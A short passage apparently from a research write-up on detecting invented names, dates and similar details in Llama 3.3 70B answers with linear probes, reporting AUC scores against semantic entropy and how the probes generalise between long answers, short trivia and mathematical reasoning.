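On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers and takes more compute, reached 0.71. Retraining small parts of the language model along with the probe raised the AUC to 0.90, but that result no longer describes a probe on the original model. These scores cover only the labelled names, dates and similar details, so they don't measure how often the probe would raise false alarms at ordinary words.

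Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short trivia answers, but probes trained only on short answers did much worse on long ones. The probes could also detect wrong answers in mathematical reasoning, although their training labels marked only invented details.
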